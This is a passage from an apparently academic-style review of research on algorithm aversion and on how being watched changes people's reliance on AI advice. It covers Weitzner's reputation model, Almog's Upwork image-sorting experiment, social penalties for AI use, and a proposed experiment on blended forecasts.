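Blending can hide something here only if the final forecast matches the analyst's prediction in some disagreements and the algorithm's in others. One way to arrange this is to let each analyst tell the system how much weight to give her prediction. A low-skill analyst would choose a low weight, because that makes the final forecast more likely to be right, and a high-skill analyst would choose a high one. Both could then accept the blend every time. Average accuracy would be 0.61, the same as when only the analyst sees the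 algorithm's answer, and the manager would learn just as little about skill.

But the weights would have to stay private. If the manager could see them, a low weight would be an admission of low skill, so analysts would overstate their confidence. The system could instead calculate the weights from each analyst's past results, but a company with good enough records for that could show them to the manager, who would then learn little more from overrides.

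Even with private weights, a manager who sees an analyst reject the blend might take it as a sign of brilliance. Analysts never reject the blend in equilibrium, so the manager's interpretation has to rest on something other than Bayes' rule. If managers admired such overrides, low-skill analysts would start making them. The arrangement is stable only if managers understand that the blend already includes a skilled analyst's knowledge, and so see no special merit in rejecting it.

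Blending can do more when workers forecast quantities, where Weitzner's sign of skill is the distance from the algorithm's number. In the earlier example, the sales forecaster predicts 100, the algorithm predicts 140 and the recommended average is 120. That average changes whenever her forecast does, so it doesn't just repeat the algorithm's answer, even if every worker's forecast gets the same weight.

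Suppose she is highly skilled and thinks her own forecast deserves three quarters of the weight. She will order 110. A less skilled colleague with the same two forecasts, who thinks her own deserves only a quarter, will order 130. A manager who sees the recommendation of 120, but not the forecasts behind it, will see that both orders differ from it by 10. The manager can't tell that the first worker moved toward her own forecast and the second toward the algorithm's, so they look equally independent.

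The distances match exactly only because of the numbers chosen. If the skilled forecaster gave her own forecast 90% of the weight, she would order 104 and stand out more. But as long as the manager doesn't know the separate forecasts, a departure from the blend is weak evidence of skill, so workers gain less by faking one. Blending loses this benefit if the manager can recover the algorithm's 140 from stored records or by arithmetic.

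### Where the model applies

Weitzner says that the decisions must be important and not too frequent. Otherwise the company soon learns from results who is skilled, and workers gain little by trying to look skilled. An analyst who made one forecast a quarter would need about 55 years to make the example's 220 forecasts, while a route worker who chose drinks for dozens of vending machines every week could make that many choices in a month or two. Weitzner's model therefore fits the treasury department better than it fits Kawaguchi's vending business.

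Long-term contracts would remove the problem. If the company promised the analyst a fixed wage whatever she forecast, she would gain nothing by looking skilled. A small share in the company would be enough to make her prefer accurate forecasts, which the fixed wage alone would not do. Weitzner thinks such contracts are unlikely in practice because they may be hard to enforce, since a high-skill analyst could leave for a better offer, and because a wage that ignores performance might attract mostly low-skill applicants.

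A bonus for correct forecasts would be a less drastic way to get low-skill analysts to follow the algorithm more often. The model has no such bonus, and its analyst cares only about reputation. Real workers usually have other reasons to be right, so they would probably follow good advice more often than the model predicts.

Whether workers contradict the algorithm at all also depends on whether they know how skilled they are. Most economic models of experts who make forecasts to impress someone predict conformity. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) describes their common theme as "reputational herding", in which people slant their reports toward what the listener already believes. Weitzner notes that the experts in these models usually don't know how skilled they are, whereas the workers in his model do. A new analyst who has no idea whether she is any good might well stay close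 to the algorithm for safety.

The opposite prediction predates Weitzner's paper. In *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, Levy (2004) found that decision-makers with reputational concerns contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often. Some of them avoid asking for advice even when it is free. Advisers who care only about the outcome expect to be contradicted, so they distort their recommendations to compensate. An algorithm's designers could do the same, and its displayed recommendation would then differ from its actual prediction. Almog also points to a 2020 model by Dai and Singh, in which reputational concerns lead decision-makers to avoid informative diagnostic tools. Weitzner adds a worker who knows her own skill and an algorithm that is more accurate than bad workers but less accurate than good ones.

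The model's least realistic assumption may be that workers know whether they can beat the algorithm. An analyst who wrongly believes she can will override it whether or not anyone is watching. Hiding the algorithm's answer from her manager would prevent only the overrides she makes to look skilled.

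## Do people rely less on AI when others can see it?

People did rely less on AI in the experiment that tests this most directly. Almog hired 450 freelancers to sort images with an AI's help, and told some of them that the person judging them would see how often they switched from their own answer to the AI's. Those workers switched less often and made more mistakes. But they were responding to what they thought the evaluator wanted, and employers want different things. Some now demand visible AI use, and their staff use it more, or at least appear to.

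### The image-sorting job

Almog, of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, advertised the job in July 2025 on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, under the company name BuildingAI. It paid $10 for about half an hour. Everyone he hired lived in the United States and had done data entry or similar work on the platform before, so this looked like an ordinary short job for a client.

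Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear or oven. The worker chose a category before seeing the AI's answer. If the two disagreed, the worker could keep their own answer or switch to the AI's, but couldn't choose a third. Almog told everyone that the AI was right 85 per cent of the time and that it occasionally missed images that people find easy.

An HR specialist, also a freelancer on Upwork, would score the workers from 0 to 100. The scores would help decide which 30 per cent got an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. For 150 workers, the specialist would see only the share of final answers that were correct. For the other 299 (one worker withdrew their data), the specialist would also see how often the worker had switched. All the workers knew what the specialist would see about them. They also knew that the specialist had instructions to favour whoever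 would be most accurate in another session with the same AI, so in principle they had nothing to gain by looking independent.

| | Specialist sees accuracy only | Specialist also sees reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched to the AI's answer, when it disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| First answer correct | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Final answer correct | 79.1% | 76.4% |

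On a batch of 50 images, that is about two fewer switches and between one and two more mistakes. The small difference in first answers could easily be chance. The drops in switching and final accuracy are statistically significant at the 1 per cent level. Almog found no sign that they came from workers of a particular gender, ethnicity, education or level of experience.

Workers whose reliance was visible did not make up for the lost help. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but the answers were no better. Their extra refusals of the AI's advice were also about as well chosen as random ones. To test this, Almog randomly cancelled 14 per cent of the switches in the records of workers with hidden reliance, which lowered their reliance to the other group's level. The AI's help had added 23.8 percentage points to these workers' accuracy. After the cancellations it added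 20.4, compared with 20.3 for workers with visible reliance.

### Does it help if the evaluator already trusts the worker?

An evaluator who knows nothing else about a freelancer might infer a lot from how often she relies on the AI. Almog therefore told half of the workers with visible reliance that he had assured the specialist they were carefully screened and had a good record on the platform. He expected this to weaken the effect. Switching fell by 4.6 percentage points among workers who got this message and by 4.0 among those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell by nearly the same amount in both groups.

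When Almog asked workers afterwards, they often said that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they had tried to meet them by using the AI less. This is a plausible explanation for why the reassurance backfired. But one sentence from a new client is much weaker reassurance than years of working together, and a radiologist whose department head has seen hundreds of her diagnoses may feel differently about accepting one from an AI.

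### What workers think reliance says about them

After the sorting, Almog asked workers to choose a sentence for the public feedback on their Upwork profiles, which future clients would read. The sentence could describe them as hard-working, skilled, or confident in their own judgement. Workers in the visible group also learned that the feedback would report whether they had used the AI more or less than average.

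| Trait chosen | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 57.3% | 48.7% |
| Skill | 30.8% | 25.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement | 11.9% | 25.8% |

Since workers could pick only one trait, choosing confidence meant giving up the chance to signal effort or skill. Almog concludes that workers fear looking unsure of their own judgement when they rely heavily on AI. His instructions may have exaggerated the effect, because they reminded the visible group that heavy reliance might worry future employers and that the chosen sentence could help. But the reminder didn't mention confidence, so it doesn't easily explain why workers moved toward that trait and away from the other two. His conclusion also fits a later questionnaire, in which 283 workers rated confidence lowest when asked what mattered in dealing with employers in general, but highest for work involving AI.

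In the end, the feedback did not include anyone's AI use. Northwestern's ethics committee was concerned that disclosing it might harm workers, so Almog asked those affected whether they wanted it included. About 30 per cent said no, and he left it out for everybody.

To test whether workers were right to expect a penalty, Almog had 93 rehired workers from the visible group score other returning workers before starting their second job. Each scored 20 real profiles, which showed only accuracy and reliance on the AI. They had a reason to score carefully, because a higher score made a worker more likely to become their partner, and they would earn 25 cents for each of their partner's correct answers.

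On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by one point, and an extra percentage point of reliance lowered it by 0.36. At these weights, someone who was right 80 per cent of the time and switched answers on 20 per cent of images would score slightly higher than someone who was right 90 per cent of the time and switched on 50 per cent. Reliance had a statistically detectable effect on the scores that 70 evaluators gave, and 69 of them gave lower scores to profiles that relied more on AI.

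Evaluators could have penalized reliance without being prejudiced. Of two workers with the same final accuracy, the one who switched less probably got more images right unaided, so an evaluator might reasonably expect her to do better in the next session. Whether 0.36 is too large a penalty depends on how well reliance in the first job predicted accuracy in the second, among workers who were equally accurate in the first. These evaluators had also read, during the feedback exercise, that heavy reliance might worry employers, which may have made them harsher. The 0.36 figure describes how workers judged one another, not how the HR specialist judged them.

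### The cutoff rule

Almog's model of the decision is simple. A worker who disagrees with the AI has some level of confidence in her own answer. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever that confidence is below the AI's accuracy. If reliance also costs her something, switching has to gain enough accuracy to cover the cost, so she switches less readily:

switch when confidence < AI's accuracy − expected penalty

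The penalty is the gain in accuracy that would offset one more switch in the evaluator's eyes. Suppose a worker is 60 per cent sure that a blurred shape is a bear, and the AI says it is a dog. When nobody can see her reliance, the cutoff is 0.85, so she switches and raises her expected accuracy on that image by 0.85 − 0.60, or 0.25. If her reliance is visible and she expects the evaluator to penalise it by 0.36, as the workers themselves did, the cutoff drops to 0.85 − 0.36, or 0.49. The 0.25 gain in accuracy is now smaller than the 0.36 penalty to her reputation, so she keeps her answer. Being watched changes her decision only when her confidence is between 0.49 and 0.85, because below that range she switches either way and above it she keeps her answer either way.

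Almog assumes that the AI's disagreement doesn't lower the worker's confidence. If it did, she would see more to gain from switching. If the AI's mistakes are spread evenly over the other categories, a worker who updated her beliefs correctly would have a cutoff of about 0.71 under the same penalty, so she would switch to the dog even with the evaluator watching.

With either cutoff, a worker who fears a penalty of 0.36 gives up only those switches that would gain her less than 0.36 each. The real workers gave up switches worth about 0.63 each on average, since their accuracy fell by 2.7 points while their switching fell by 4.3. By their own scoring weights, the lower reliance would have raised their score by about 1.5 points and the lower accuracy would have lowered it by 2.7. Perhaps they feared a much harsher evaluator than they turned out to be themselves. The lottery comparison suggests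 they were less calculating than that. They felt they ought to refuse the AI more often but didn't really know which refusals would do little harm to their accuracy. The model gets the direction of the effect right but probably overstates how well workers chose which switches to give up.

### How much of this could blending fix?

Almog varied what the evaluator could see but did not blend anyone's input into the AI's answer, so his experiment gives no direct evidence that blended recommendations would make people more willing to accept advice. It supports an earlier step in the argument, that visible deference has a downside for people and they will sacrifice accuracy to avoid it.

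As in Weitzner's model, blending would help only if the evaluator could not see the separate answers, but the software in this job records all of them.

Any form of concealment could also recover only part of the lost accuracy. A worker who switched to the AI's answer at every disagreement would have matched its 85 per cent accuracy. Workers with visible reliance fell 8.6 points short of that and workers with hidden reliance 5.9 points short, so being watched by the specialist accounts for less than a third of the shortfall. Workers with hidden reliance still kept their own answer in 36 per cent of disagreements. Some of those decisions were good, since about a quarter of these workers ended up more accurate than the AI alone.

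In a companion experiment on Prolific, a site where people take part in paid studies, Almog found that concern about their image can lead people to use AI recommendations less, even when that image has no financial consequences.

### How observers judge people who use AI

The HR specialist was only one freelancer, but other researchers have asked larger numbers of people to judge mostly hypothetical AI users. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four online experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Dolan (2025) describes each experiment in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first experiment, 497 people imagined doing a task at work with either generative AI or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and more replaceable, and said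 they would be less likely to mention the tool they had used.

In the second, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, from a colleague or from nobody. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less independent than both other groups, so they weren't just penalizing people for needing help.

The later results are more mixed. In a hiring task, 1,718 people chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did, knowing their own pay would depend on the candidate's performance. Participants who didn't use AI tended to choose the non-users, while frequent users tended to choose the daily users. In the last experiment, with 1,006 participants, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and obviously suited to AI, such as sending personalised emails.

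On that evidence, Almog's workers should have had little to fear, since their digital task was built around an AI. One explanation for the difference is that Reif and colleagues told participants that a candidate used AI, whereas everyone in Almog's job used it and the profiles differed in how often a worker had deferred to it. An evaluator can approve of someone who uses a good tool and still think less of someone who keeps replacing her own answers with the tool's.

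Doctors seem to make a similar distinction. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins Medicine to each read one of three accounts of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. The physician either used no AI, used generative AI as the main basis for the decision, or used it to check a decision.

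| The physician's use of AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the primary decision-making tool | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Raters scored the physician's skill more than two points lower when the physician let the AI lead, and a little under one point lower when the physician used it as a check. They still saw some value in the technology, rating its usefulness for accurate assessments at 4.30 out of 7, and at 4.96 for a version customised for their own institution. The sample is a weakness, because the raters were volunteers from a mailing list of some 4,000 clinicians. They also judged a stranger on a single case, whereas real colleagues would know how the physician's other patients had fared.

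Members of the public distinguished less between kinds of AI use. *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 1,276 adults, found that people's ratings of a doctor's competence fell from 3.85 points to 3.66 when the doctor used AI for diagnosis and to 3.71 when the AI only did administrative work. The difference between the kinds of AI use was not statistically significant, so the mere mention of AI may be enough to lower patients' ratings. In that case, a blend that hides how much the doctor deferred to AI wouldn't improve those ratings much. The penalty may not fade as younger patients replace older ones. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, which tested fictitious advertisements for family doctors on 1,030 people, younger participants penalised AI use more.

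Observers in these vignettes can't inspect the work itself, so they might rate AI users lower just because they expect AI to produce worse work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Research: The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, ruled this out by showing reviewers identical computer code and changing only the account of how an engineer had written it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower on average, and the drop was larger for women and older workers.

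### Hiding it instead

Almog's workers could not hide their switches, so they could look less reliant only by relying less. Someone who uses a chatbot at home before a meeting can also look less reliant by not mentioning it.

Ling, Kale and Imas, in *Underreporting of AI Use* (2026), asked 338 university students about their own AI use and then about their peers'. This is a standard method for studying embarrassing habits, since people who won't admit to one will often attribute it to their friends. About 60 per cent said they used AI, but the students put the figure for their peers at nearly 90 per cent. The researchers showed these results to a second group of students, who mostly explained the gap by shame and worry about seeming unable to do the work.

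In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas said that the true figure was probably close to 90 per cent, but conceded that the team had no record of what students actually did. The public broadcaster KQED points out that students may also overestimate how much their peers use AI, which could be true even if Imas is right. Unlike most employees, students also have to worry that their university may treat using AI as cheating.

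Workplace interviews show a similar pattern in more detail. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 conversations in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. A language model did most of the sorting, and human coders checked samples. Where AI could hide a worker's uncertainty, 93 per cent of the accounts described using it to do so or letting it happen, and hardly anyone resisted. People were far more careful to ensure they could vouch for the finished work, for example by checking every citation before signing a report.

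These workers mix their own input with the AI's themselves. When someone rewrites an AI's draft and sends it under her own name, her manager can't tell how much of the judgement in it is hers, and the firm has no stored inputs that would show it. Generative AI has therefore made attribution unclear in much office work, without anyone designing a system to do so. How much people disclose also depends on whom they are telling. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), some respondents would tell colleagues about their AI use but not clients, and one lecturer would not share a failed AI experiment with colleagues who were devoted to the technology.

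### When employers reward visible use

That lecturer's problem is becoming common. According to The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026), the consultancy told some senior staff that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of the tools, then began collecting their weekly log-ins in February 2026. A rule like that makes it safer for staff to be seen using AI.

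The best evidence on what happens next comes from a Chinese medical-device company. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the full text of every query that about 5,000 of its employees sent to an internal AI assistant. In the assistant's first month, March 2025, 14.8 per cent of them tried it. The company then required everyone to send at least 200 queries a month and threatened to fine employees who repeatedly fell short 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. By the end of June, 59.1 per cent had used it. The requirement took effect in every branch at the same time, so there is no comparison group, but such a large increase straight after a threat of fines is hard to attribute to anything else.

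Much of the new use was for show. Of the employees who used the assistant, 12 per cent sent exactly 200 queries in a month and 95 per cent sent no more than 220. Employees sent queries more than twice as fast in the last working days of the month. Nearly a third of queries were unrelated to work or repeated one the employee had already sent that month.

The company began cutting the target to 100 in July, but branches switched at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. The lower target reduced usage by about 29 queries per employee per month, about 26 of which were repeated or off-task. Sales rose by 7 per cent among the roughly 500 salespeople for whom the researchers had data. The researchers can't say whether this was because staff wasted less time or used the assistant better, and the sales data come from only eight branches.

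American technology companies have had similar trouble with tokens, the small units of text by which AI firms measure usage. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta and Amazon scrapped internal rankings of token use after employees gave AI useless tasks to raise their positions. Amazon had said that the numbers would not count in performance reviews, but according to Allwork.Space, several employees suspected that managers were watching them. A Microsoft engineer told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* about inflating token use for fear of being seen to use too few. This is the reverse of Almog's image concern, and it also distorts behaviour.

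In his model, if a manager rewards reliance, the penalty becomes negative and the cutoff rises above the AI's accuracy. A reward worth 0.10 of accuracy raises the cutoff from 0.85 to 0.95, so a worker who is 90 per cent sure of her answer will drop it for an AI that is right 85 per cent of the time. Accuracy falls in the model whenever the evaluator rewards or penalises reliance itself.

But companies that count queries or log-ins are measuring use rather than deference, since an employee can send 200 queries a month without acting on any of the replies. Almog's evaluators, by contrast, penalised people for deferring to AI. The same person can face both pressures. A consultant, for example, may need the log-ins for promotion and also need the partners to believe that the advice in her reports is her own. Software that openly includes her forecast would suit her, because colleagues could see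 her use it every day without being able to tell how often she deferred to it.

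## Is it hidden deference or having a say that raises acceptance?

Having a say is enough to raise acceptance. In several experiments, people chose an algorithm much more often once they could adjust its answers slightly, even though nobody was judging how far they relied on it. But that probably doesn't explain why the Tokyo route workers Kawaguchi studied followed an algorithm's advice more when it used their forecasts, because they had always been free to ignore the advice. Hidden deference could have contributed, as could several other factors.

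### Why accept advice with your own forecast in it?

Suppose the sales forecaster who expects 100 would reject the algorithm's 140 but accept the blended 120. She may simply like having some control over the result. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) cites a review by Burton and colleagues that lists a lack of perceived control among five main causes of algorithm aversion.

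She may also feel that the number is partly hers, a feeling psychologists call psychological ownership. This is different from control, because she can feel that a forecast she submitted last week is hers even though she can no longer change it.

A more practical reason is that 120 may well be more accurate, if her forecast accounts for the roadworks and the algorithm's doesn't. Or she may accept 120 just because it is closer to 100, in which case she would have accepted it from an algorithm that didn't use her forecast.

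Hidden deference matters if a manager, client or colleague might think less of a forecaster for deferring to the algorithm. If nobody is watching, it can only protect her self-image. She may not want to admit to herself that software forecasts better than she does, and she can avoid admitting it when the final number includes her own forecast.

### Adjusting the algorithm's answer

The best-known evidence that having a say raises acceptance comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 American high-school students had ranked in a maths test. Participants saw nine facts about each student and could use a statistical model based on the same facts, which they knew was off by an average of 17.5 percentiles (hundredths of the ranking).

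Before starting, participants chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $5. When they had to take the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76 per cent chose it. When they could overrule the model completely, but for only 10 of the 20 students, 73 per cent chose it.

A second study, with 816 people online, tested smaller adjustments. When participants couldn't change the model's forecasts, 47 per cent chose to use it. That rose to 71 per cent when they could change forecasts by a maximum of either 10 or 5 percentiles, and to 68 per cent when the limit was 2. Those who chose the model with a limit of 2 changed its forecasts by only 1.3 percentiles on average. Simmons told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that people who won't use an algorithm 100 per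 cent of the way will use it 99 per cent of the way.

The freedom to adjust also made forecasts more accurate in both studies, because more people used the model. A third study, with 818 people, shows how much the choice of method mattered. After trying one method for ten forecasts, participants chose how to make ten more:

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error in percentiles |
|---|---|
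| Adjust the model by up to 10 | 17.9 |
| Use the model unchanged | 18.2 |
| See the model's forecast and change it freely | 20.3 |
| Use own forecasts only | 24.5 |

Since people chose their own method, the groups may have differed in other ways too.

Improved accuracy and closeness to participants' own views do not explain these results well. The model already had every fact the participants had, so they had no private information to add. A change of 2 percentiles can't do much to reduce an average error of 17.5, or bring a distant forecast close to someone's own view. Participants also decided whether to use the model before they saw any of its forecasts. They may still have hoped to correct its mistakes without working out how little 2 percentiles would achieve. Each person saw only one limit, and someone offered 2 might have found it too small if they had also seen an offer of 10.

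Hidden deference fits the results even less well. Dietvorst and colleagues paid participants for accuracy and describe no one evaluating them. In the laboratory, participants reported their bonus to a manager, but the bonus depended only on their accuracy. A forecast within 2 percentiles of the model's would also hide almost nothing from an observer who knew the model's answer.

Self-image is harder to rule out. Participants who changed a forecast from 61 to 62 knew that the 61 came from the algorithm, so they were unlikely to think they had done the work themselves. But they could still tell themselves that they had made the final decision.

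People seem to want some control over forecasts whether a person or a model makes them. In a supplementary experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants an earlier participant's forecasts instead of the model's. Permission to adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share choosing the human's from 21 to 41 per cent, and the share choosing the model's from 46 to 69 per cent. The two increases are nearly the same, although one might expect a better forecaster to threaten self-image more when it is a machine.

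Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, found a small extra effect for algorithms. Their 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, did the same maths-test task but chose between a model and another person, knowing that both were equally accurate. Those who had to accept the chosen forecast unchanged preferred the model 66 per cent of the time, and those who could adjust it did so 7 percentage points more often. Since they could have adjusted the person's forecasts equally freely, a general liking for control should not have changed their preference. Nobody was watching here either, and the researchers had no access to identifying information.

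### Newer tests

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) replicated the basic result in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, using a different task in which 280 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day. Rentals averaged 190 bikes an hour, and the model was typically off by 80. Of the participants who couldn't change its predictions, 51 per cent chose it, compared with 74 per cent of those who could change them by up to 50 bikes. Average errors fell from 128 bikes to 110.

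Half of the participants also saw charts of how the model used each factor, such as temperature. The charts didn't significantly change how many people chose the model, so understanding an algorithm doesn't seem to substitute well for being able to change its answer. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that adjusting a prediction may give people a sense of ownership, but they did not measure this. Wanting to correct the model was sometimes reasonable, since 68 participants beat it, 67 of whom had been able to see its predictions.

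An experiment on setting prices suggests the same answer. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), more participants adopted an algorithm when it recommended prices than when it set them, and the gap widened over further rounds. But adopting an algorithm that only recommends prices commits people to very little, since they can ignore its recommendations.

The research lacks professional participants. Massey and Simmons told Knowledge at Wharton that they wanted to test people with real money at stake, but a field experiment of that kind still seems to be missing. The 2026 trial at the Chinese vending retailer varied how freely workers could override an algorithm, but it measured stock and sales, and the workers had to use the system.

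Massey gave an anecdote about helping graduate schools rank applicants with a model. Staff were free to change the order. They were sceptical of the model at first, but over time they came to use its rankings almost unchanged. If they had been making changes mainly to look independent, they would have had reason to keep making them. But Massey didn't say whether anyone was comparing their decisions with the model's.

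### Influencing what goes into the algorithm

With a blended recommendation, people influence what goes into the advice instead of changing what comes out. *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion* (Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues, 2021) compared these two kinds of influence. At a German university, 157 students forecast a share price over ten periods and could choose to be paid based on a computer's forecasts instead of their own. One group had no influence over the computer's forecasts. Another could change each forecast by up to €5, with the share price averaging €100. A third could choose once, on a four-step scale, how heavily the computer would weigh the mood of investors.

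| What participants could influence | Chose the computer | Average error of those who chose it | Average error of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | €13.40 | €16.18 |
| The final forecast | 69% | €13.52 | €15.14 |
| The weight on investors' mood | 58% | €13.30 | €15.15 |

People who relied on their own forecasts were off by €18.28 on average, so both kinds of influence made groups more accurate mainly by getting more members to use the computer.

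Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that people want the final say and that influence over the input isn't enough, because only the rise to 69 per cent was statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong for groups of about 50 people. On these figures, the true effect of the input setting could plausibly be anything from a drop of 5 percentage points to a rise of 33, and the difference between 58 and 69 per cent could easily be chance. The comparison was also uneven, because participants could change the final forecast ten times but the input only once, and they knew that investors' mood mattered less to the price than the other three factors did.

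As in the other experiments, nobody judged the participants' reliance on the computer. They sat at separated desks, and the experimenter watched them only to prevent talking and cheating.

Other studies of input also found little effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a 2023 paper that shares its title with the earlier one, Cheng and Chouldechova found that people were more willing to use a model if they could choose the type of algorithm behind it, but not if they could change which facts it used. Influence over both the model and its final answer worked no better than influence over just one of them. Cheng and Chouldechova only partly reproduced the original result on adjusting answers, and they warn about reproducibility.

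In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, Kornowicz and Thommes (2024) asked 216 people to make medical diagnoses and predict football results with a model's help. When asked who should select the facts that the model used, participants most often chose a combination of experts and an algorithm. But other participants, who were randomly assigned a selection method, followed the model's advice equally often whoever had selected the facts. Letting people choose the method didn't change how often they followed the advice either. A company that asks its staff whether they want human expertise in the software may therefore learn very little about whether they will follow the software's advice.

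These results make control an unlikely explanation for what happened in Tokyo. The route workers could refuse any drink on the list whether or not the algorithm used their forecasts, so they already had the kind of control that works best in the laboratory. If Cheng's result carries over, also giving them a say over the input should have added nothing.

However, contributing a forecast differs from setting a weight or choosing which facts a model uses. A student who moves a dial for investors' mood gives the model no new information and can't recognise her own opinion in the result. A worker's prediction for lemon tea may contain real knowledge, pull the advice toward her view and feel like her own work. Unlike the students, the vending workers also had an employer. Acceptance in Tokyo could have risen because workers felt the advice was partly theirs, because it was more accurate, because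 it was closer to their own views or because it hid their deference. The laboratory studies of input hardly test any of these explanations.

### How much could closeness explain?

Closeness is worth examining because blending always moves a number toward the person's own forecast. In *Advice Design to Increase the Use of Advice with an Interval*, Kagawa, Honda and Nosato (2024) used the weight of advice to measure how distance affects people's use of advice. They asked 100 people in Japan to forecast passenger numbers on the New York subway, then showed them a range, such as 130 plus or minus 2, that supposedly came from an AI.

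Participants gave the advice the most weight when the gap between their first answer and the nearer end of the range was about 18 per cent of the range's midpoint. They gave it less weight when the gap was larger. When their first answer already fell inside the range, they tended to keep it.

Ignoring the width of the range, the algorithm's 140 is 29 per cent away from the forecaster's 100 on this measure, and the blended 120 is 17 per cent away. Blending would therefore bring the advice almost exactly to the distance at which Kagawa's participants used it most. The resulting greater use of the advice would be a change in behaviour, on top of the arithmetical rise in the weight of advice that blending causes. It wouldn't require a manager, or require the forecaster to feel control or ownership, or even to know that the algorithm had used her forecast.

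The best distance will differ between tasks. In an older experiment by Yaniv, which Schultze (2015) describes, people gave the most weight to the nearest advice and the least to the furthest. But both experiments found that people discount distant advice.

Closeness to the forecaster's own number may also build trust. *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, by Jaquiery and Yeung, summarises earlier research that found people are more influenced by advisers who tend to agree with their first opinions. A system that includes the forecaster's number will seem to agree with her more often. After a few months, she may trust it more than a plain algorithm of the same quality, even when it recommends something she didn't expect.

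### An experiment that would separate them

The explanations differ in when they expect the use of someone's forecast to matter.

| Explanation | Using the forecast should help most when | It should help little when |
|---|---|---|
| Control | the person has no other influence on the result | the person can already change or reject the advice |
| Ownership | the person knows that the advice contains the forecast | the person doesn't know |
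| Accuracy | the person believes they know something the algorithm doesn't | the algorithm already has the same facts |
| Closeness | the forecast and the algorithm's answer are far apart | they nearly agree |
| Hiding deference from others | an evaluator sees only the blended advice | the evaluator also sees the algorithm's separate answer, or nobody is evaluating |
| Hiding deference from oneself | the person can't see the algorithm's separate answer | the person can see it |

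An experiment could test for hidden deference by independently varying whether the advice uses the worker's forecast and whether an evaluator sees the algorithm's own prediction. A researcher could hire freelancers to forecast sales, as Almog hired people to sort images, and tell them that the evaluator will help decide who gets more work. Everyone would write down a forecast before seeing any advice, so that being asked for an opinion couldn't explain a difference between groups. Half would then receive the algorithm's own prediction, and half an average of that prediction and their forecast.

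The evaluator would see every worker's recommendation, final order and eventual sales. For half of the workers in each group, the evaluator would also see a separate figure for what the algorithm predicted by itself. All the workers would know what the evaluator could see about them. The results might look like this, with invented figures for how many workers accept the recommendation unchanged:

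| Advice | Evaluator sees only the recommendation | Evaluator also sees the algorithm's separate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 40% | 40% |
| Includes the worker's forecast | 60% | 50% |

With plain advice, the algorithm's separate answer is the same number as the recommendation, so showing it should change nothing. Using the forecast raises acceptance by 20 percentage points when the evaluator sees only the recommendation, but by 10 when the evaluator also sees the algorithm's answer. Hidden deference would account for about half of the increase. If both figures in the bottom row were 60 per cent, hidden deference would account for none of it, at least in that job.

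The bottom row is important because the workers in its two groups have the same freedom to change the advice, the same knowledge of how the system produced it and the same kind of numbers on their screens. Explanations based on control, ownership, accuracy and closeness all predict that the two groups will behave alike. If each worker made only one decision, the researcher would need nearly 400 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 50 and 60 per cent. Fewer would be enough if each worker made many forecasts.

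The evaluator has to see the recommendation in every group. If the evaluator saw only the final orders in the left-hand column, workers with plain advice could also defer unnoticed. Blending would then not make deference any harder to detect, and the experiment could miss hidden deference even where it was strong.

Another difficulty is that anyone who knows the weights can work out the worker's forecast of 100 from the blended 120 and the algorithm's 140. Workers might then reject the blended advice because they worry about the evaluator seeing a poor first forecast, rather than about looking dependent on software. Keeping the weights from the evaluator would mostly prevent this. The workers also need to expect the evaluator to dislike deference, because at a company that rewards reliance on AI, showing the algorithm's answer might make them accept more of the advice.

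To test self-image, the researcher could run a version with no evaluator and show the worker the algorithm's separate answer in half of the cases. Even then, ownership would be hard to separate from self-image, because a worker who sees that the algorithm predicted 140 may also feel that the 120 is less her own.

There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist under another name, since research on advice is spread across economics, psychology and computer science. The job in Almog's study already has an evaluator, a reason to care about the evaluator's opinion and a record of every first answer. Replacing the pictures with sales forecasts, which the software could average, would add most of what the new experiment still needs.

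## Are people easier to persuade when they cannot see why the AI disagrees?

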